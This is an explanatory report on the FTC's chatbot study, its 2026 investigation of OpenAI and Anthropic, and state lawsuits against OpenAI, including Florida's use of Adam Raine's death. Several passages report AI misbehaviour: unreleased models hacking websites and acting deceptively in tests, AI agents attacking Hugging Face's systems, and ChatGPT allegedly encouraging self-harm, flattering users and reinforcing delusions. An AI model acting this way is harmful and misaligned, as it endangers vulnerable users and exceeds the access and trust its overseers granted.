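The politics also favoured a study. In July the White House had urged agencies including the FTC to show more restraint in AI investigations and to drop cases that put innovation at risk, according to Insurance Journal. The commissioners wrote in their resolution that they must give AI "the room to innovate". A 6(b) study let them question the companies without accusing any of them.

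The study had support in both parties. In *Chairman Guthrie and Ranking Member Pallone Applaud FTC Decision* (2025), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's senior Republican and senior Democrat said they were alarmed by recent incidents and that "additional investigation is needed". Holyoak hoped the findings would inform lawmakers as well as the FTC.

Almost a year later, Ambrose (2026) made a similar case for caution in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned against "moral panic". She preferred parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards for documented harms. A good FTC report would help document those harms, but legislators may have to wait a long time for one.

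### The case for acting sooner

On 21 October 2025, Schiff and Padilla (2025), California's two Democratic senators, wrote to Ferguson that Adam's death "underscores the stakes". They welcomed the FTC's review but wanted it to go further, and asked for a briefing by 31 October. They presented much of the family's account as fact, whereas Meador had written "allegedly".

The senators called the review "upcoming" and cited the Bloomberg story of 4 September, although the FTC had issued its orders almost six weeks before their letter. Those orders already covered much of what the senators wanted to add, including parental controls, sexual content, marketing and design choices that keep young people talking. Their clearest addition was a request for data on heavy users, especially teenagers, who abruptly stopped using a service after the company's systems had flagged them for self-harm. The data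 could not show why someone had stopped, since people also lose interest or change accounts, but they would help investigators look for other cases like Adam's that no family had taken to court.

Schiff and Padilla also wanted companies to report safeguard failures to independent bodies and to face "clear consequences" if they failed to protect minors. The FTC cannot impose such consequences through a study, so on this point the senators were in effect asking for enforcement or new rules. The FTC does not appear to have published a reply.

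Delay matters because many young people already rely on chatbots when they are in distress. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used one for mental health advice in 2025, according to the GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 brief by Congress's audit agency. The products also change faster than the FTC can study them. OpenAI had released GPT-5, the successor to the model in the Raine case, before the FTC issued its orders.

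The FTC could have opened a separate investigation of one company while the others answered its general questions. In their resolution, the commissioners directed staff to use "any and all compulsory process available" and cited the section of the FTC Act that governs civil investigative demands. Judging by their statements, two of the three commissioners were at least as worried about holding back the industry as about moving too slowly, which is a plausible reason they did not open a separate investigation.

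In November, Commissioner Meador told Miller and Kowarski (2025), in *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots*, that the potential harm to children was "particularly acute". But he said the agency should avoid "any kind of ex ante regulation of an entire industry", meaning rules that apply before anyone has shown that a particular company did wrong. That leaves enforcement against individual companies, which requires an investigation.

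### What became of the study

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a staff report or the companies' answers, or to have announced any enforcement action that it attributes to the study. The answers were due more than a year ago. It is not public whether all seven companies met the deadline or negotiated narrower demands, as the order allowed.

In February 2026, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the senators who lead the Special Committee on Aging, wrote to Ferguson as though the study was still going on. They welcomed the FTC's assessment of chatbots' effects on children and raised the risks to older adults and people with disabilities. The commissioners had named the elderly as a vulnerable group in their resolution, but the order puts everyone 25 or older in a single age group.

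Fifteen months without a report is not unusual. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a public report often comes years after the orders, because staff have to obtain and review the information, write the report and get the commission's approval to release it. The FTC (2025) published its staff report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies about a year after ordering the companies to answer. Its study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years. Holyoak, who had pressed hardest for the chatbot study, has since left the commission.

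### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened a law-enforcement investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but other events prompted it. At the end of September, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and other companies, CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

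Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, wrote that the FTC's demands were more than 50 pages each. They followed incidents in which unreleased AI models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. A source told Curi that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but would not discuss the investigation further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

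| | 2025 study | 2026 investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 6(b) orders | Civil investigative demands |
| Recipients | Seven companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic first, with demands to other AI organisations planned |
| Subject | Companion chatbots, especially their effects on children and teenagers | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy |
| Possible result | A public report | A lawsuit or a binding order |

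No public source appears to connect the investigation with the study. Curi does not mention the study. She notes that a group of states sued OpenAI on the day of the demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety, but she presents the lawsuit as context and not as the FTC's reason for acting.

The two inquiries could still overlap. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, its marketing documents would be relevant to a deception case. The FTC has now demanded such documents using a power designed for law enforcement. The agency presumably also has OpenAI's sworn answers from 2025 about testing, complaints and rejected safeguards. No public evidence shows that its investigators have used those answers or are looking into Adam Raine's death.

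## The states that moved from warnings to lawsuits

While the FTC studied companion chatbots, 42 attorneys general sent another letter to the 13 recipients of the August multistate letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), a press release of 10 December. They were worried about sycophantic and delusional replies, and this time they demanded robust safety testing, clear warnings to consumers and recall procedures. They also asked the companies to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey and to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The demand for recall procedures fits the families' view that a chatbot is a product, because recalls are a remedy for defective products.

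The attorneys general listed five incidents in which six people died, four of them adults. One incident was "the suicide of a 16-year-old California resident", a description that fits Adam Raine, although the Pennsylvania office did not name him in its summary. Since August, the officials' concern had widened from children to vulnerable users in general.

The companies had no legal duty to comply. Ten states later sued OpenAI over harm to its users, and seven of them had signed this letter: Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Montana, Oregon and West Virginia. The other three, Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, had not signed. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware also signed, but Rob Bonta of California did not.

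### Florida sues first

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 in the state court for Highlands County. Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rely on the state's consumer-protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. They accuse OpenAI of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

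Uthmeier wants damages and permanent orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without consent. He also wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the Florida statute, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state's lawyers allege that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, though OpenAI would surely dispute that way of counting.

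By July the case had moved from Highlands County to federal court in Fort Pierce, before Judge Aileen Cannon, and the state was trying to get it back, according to Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. Florida's lawyers had expected a fight over which court would hear the case. They wrote in the complaint that they were making no federal claims and cited the federal children's privacy law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. That appears to be the latest ruling, and it decided only where the case would be heard.

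On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*), which would put limits on OpenAI before a trial. He wanted the judge to stop the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. This was much more than he had sought in June, and WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) describes the filing as dire in tone. No decision appears to be public as of early December 2026.

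### How a death in California became evidence in Florida

Florida's lawyers use Adam's death to illustrate the danger to minors, in about five of their 171 paragraphs of factual allegations. They write that ChatGPT "promoted and aided his suicide" and told him it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings". Their footnotes cite the Raines' complaint for the conversations. They then turn to deaths in Florida, beginning with the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The shooter had allegedly consulted ChatGPT, and the Florida Attorney General has opened a separate criminal investigation over the attack.

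Adam was not a Floridian, so the state cannot recover damages for his death, but it can use the death to support its claim that OpenAI deceived people in Florida. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. The state therefore has to connect what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew and what an ordinary parent would have believed.

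Florida's complaint begins with OpenAI's own marketing, a screenshot of the claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", as WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* noted. The entire first paragraph is "Not so." The state's lawyers also quote a LinkedIn post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and a web page on which the company calls safety "core to our mission". The post about teenagers is probably the most useful to the state, because judges often dismiss general talk about a company's mission as too vague to mislead anyone, whereas a parent could reasonably act on a specific assurance about teenagers.

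To show what OpenAI knew, the lawyers cite its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, in which the company warned that unsafe prompts might produce "advice on committing crimes". They repeat the account of a one-week safety evaluation for GPT-4o and allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. They quote an employee as saying "We basically failed at the process." They name Adam among five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", and add that on the day he died, Altman told a TED audience that the way to learn to build safe systems was to release them "while the stakes are relatively low". The remark is useful to the state because it suggests that OpenAI was relying on public use to discover some of the dangers, although the shared date proves nothing about what Altman knew.

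Florida does not have to produce a parent who read the LinkedIn post, because the test is what a reasonable consumer would believe. The state's lawyers argue that such a consumer would think ChatGPT was safe for a teenager, and that OpenAI withheld information about the risk that the chatbot could promote self-harm. If Adam's conversations took place as the Raines describe, they are an example of that risk.

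The order of events complicates this argument. The "safety in mind" screenshot comes from OpenAI's page on parental controls, which the company introduced in September 2025, five months after Adam died, so the claim on that page cannot have misled his parents. It may have misled later parents, and by then OpenAI had the Raines' complaint and could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. But OpenAI had also changed the product, and it can argue that a death involving GPT-4o does not disprove a statement about a newer model with parental controls. Florida would need evidence about ChatGPT as it was when OpenAI made each claim.

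OpenAI can also point to an August 2025 blog post in which it admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This weakens the charge that the company hid the problem, though few parents probably read the post. The admission is also evidence that the company knew about the problem.

Florida's lawyers did not mention the 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged for self-harm, which may be the Raines' best evidence that the company had a warning about Adam himself. They also omitted OpenAI's claim, in an answer filed six months earlier, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. They did not cite the December letter either, although Florida had signed it and it would help show what OpenAI "should have known".

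Florida's lawyers say they have personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. They allege everything else "upon information and belief", including all they write about Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. Repeating the Raine family's allegations does not prove them, so Florida would need the transcripts, or a witness who can testify about them, before it could rely on his death at trial.

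### A multistate investigation and eight more suits

On 12 June, eleven days after Florida sued, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that the coalition had asked for information on a wide range of topics. Such an investigation does not commit the states to a legal theory or remedy, and it is not publicly known whether they asked about Adam's case. OpenAI said it took their concerns seriously and would "engage constructively".

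Iowa was meanwhile preparing for a possible lawsuit. In an undated letter, Steven Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, sought approval to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for an investigation of OpenAI "and any resulting litigation". The firm would work for a contingent fee, so its pay would depend on what the state recovered. Such arrangements let a state with few lawyers take on a large company, but they give the outside firm a reason to prefer money to changes in the product. Private lawyers from Keller Postman also signed Florida's complaint.

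On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of a story from the newsletter Platformer. Iowa's Brenna Bird said the company was "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans".

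The complaints differ with each state's law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, treats Arizona's five charges as a guide to the states that rely entirely on consumer-protection law. Only some of the charges overlap with what the Raines allege:

| Arizona's charge | Main grievance | Overlap with the Raines' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings | Harm to minors and misleading marketing | Partial |
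| Concealing that a humanlike manner and sycophancy foster dependence | Harm to users of any age | Close |
| An addictive and dangerous design, without adequate testing or age checks | Harm to minors | Close |
| Unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Professional advice | None |
| Poorly secured test environments, and hacking incidents hidden from consumers | Security | None |

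Other states added their own claims. Arkansas accuses OpenAI of negligence, public nuisance, defective design and breaches of a state law on children's and teenagers' online privacy. Montana alleges under its privacy law that the company collected minors' data and precise location without consent and used manipulative design to keep them online. Iowa cites harm to older residents, for which its law allows higher penalties.

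The complaint about security arose separately from the deaths. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July, Bird led 15 states in demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued too early to include the attack. By October, the security complaint was prominent enough that the Associated Press put it in the headline before the harm to children, in a story carried by Fortune as *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

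Security concerns also explain the most drastic remedies. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models. A pause might prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not change how a chatbot already on the market answers a lonely teenager.

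It is harder to tell how much the eight states rely on Adam's death than it is for Florida. Zweifel-Keegan writes that they draw on a shared and limited set of evidence, including chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. The Raines' complaint is an obvious source of chat logs, but some of the states may not have used it. No ruling in any of the eight cases appears to be public.

### Oregon's $2 billion claim

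Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, filed a $2.035 billion lawsuit against OpenAI in Multnomah County on 17 November. He accuses the company of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Of the October and November suits, his seems closest to the Raines' concerns, since he presented it as part of a programme to protect children.

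Rayfield also gave the clearest reason for going beyond letters, saying that OpenAI "knows that ChatGPT is harming children" and "has failed to meaningfully fix" it. In other words, he did not think the parental controls of September 2025 and later changes were enough. His office said that ChatGPT conversations had "precipitated youth suicides" and cited studies in which the chatbot exposed children to harmful messages about self-harm and eating disorders. The reference to suicides would cover Adam's death but does not single it out. This case also appears to have no ruling yet.

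### Why the states did not sue together

In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the states suing OpenAI filed separately, in part because they want local juries to hear the cases. The best argument for filing separately is that consumer-protection law is state law and protects a state's own residents. A Montana jury can decide whether OpenAI misled parents in Montana, and the state can use a privacy statute that Arizona does not have. In a joint case, the states would be limited to the claims and terms they could all accept.

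Separate suits also spread the risk, since a defeat in Kansas would not bind Nebraska. They are harder to bring before one judge than the 33 private cases now in San Francisco, because no single state court has authority over the others. Florida's case returned to state court from federal court, which suggests that a state can keep its case in its own courts if it relies on its own law, although judges elsewhere may disagree.

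The states' recent experience with Meta also gave them a financial reason to sue. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they sued OpenAI after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The Platformer story gives a lower figure of $942 million for what the same consumer-protection approach had won from Meta, but it may refer to a different case.

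Separate state lawsuits could lead to conflicting orders for OpenAI, which offers much the same ChatGPT everywhere. One judge might order strict age checks that another considers an invasion of privacy. OpenAI made a related point in its reply to the October suits, saying it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a fair argument for legislation, but it is not a defense against a charge that OpenAI's own advertising was false.

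### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's main public answer is that it has already built protections for minors. In June it told reporters that it had a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, software that predicts a user's age, and tools for parents. Users whose age is uncertain get the more protective version. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards. After the October suits, it called its protections "industry-leading" but conceded that "no system can be perfect".

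Florida's lawyers had tried to answer this in advance by writing that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check "whatsoever", that the parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that even then OpenAI alerts parents only in "limited situations". The two accounts may both be largely accurate, since age prediction does not verify age and the alerts do not help a teenager whose parents never link an account. A deception case should focus more on whether OpenAI described the limits of these tools honestly than on whether the tools exist.

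OpenAI's legal defences are easier to see in the private lawsuits. In one over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow has argued that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A First Amendment defence would be strongest against claims about what ChatGPT wrote to a user. It should be weaker against a claim about OpenAI's marketing, because the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would also help it less against a claim under Florida's consumer-protection law, which covers services as well as goods.

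### What a state and a family each have to prove

To win their product-liability and negligence claims, the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT's design, the lack of warnings or OpenAI's carelessness was a substantial cause of Adam's death, but they do not have to identify a false statement by OpenAI. If they win, they can recover damages for the loss of their son.

To prove deception, Florida has to identify a misleading statement or omission, but it does not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. To win penalties, it must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that it was misleading people. Unfairness is harder to prove because, as under the FTC Act, the state has to show that the injury outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. A jury would have to consider the millions of people who use the chatbot without being harmed.

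Florida gave up part of this advantage by adding negligence and product-liability counts. Like the Raines, it must prove causation on those counts and, for strict liability, that ChatGPT is a product. Its fraud count also requires proof that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances. States like Arizona that sued only under consumer-protection law avoid most of these problems and could win even if a San Francisco jury found that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death.
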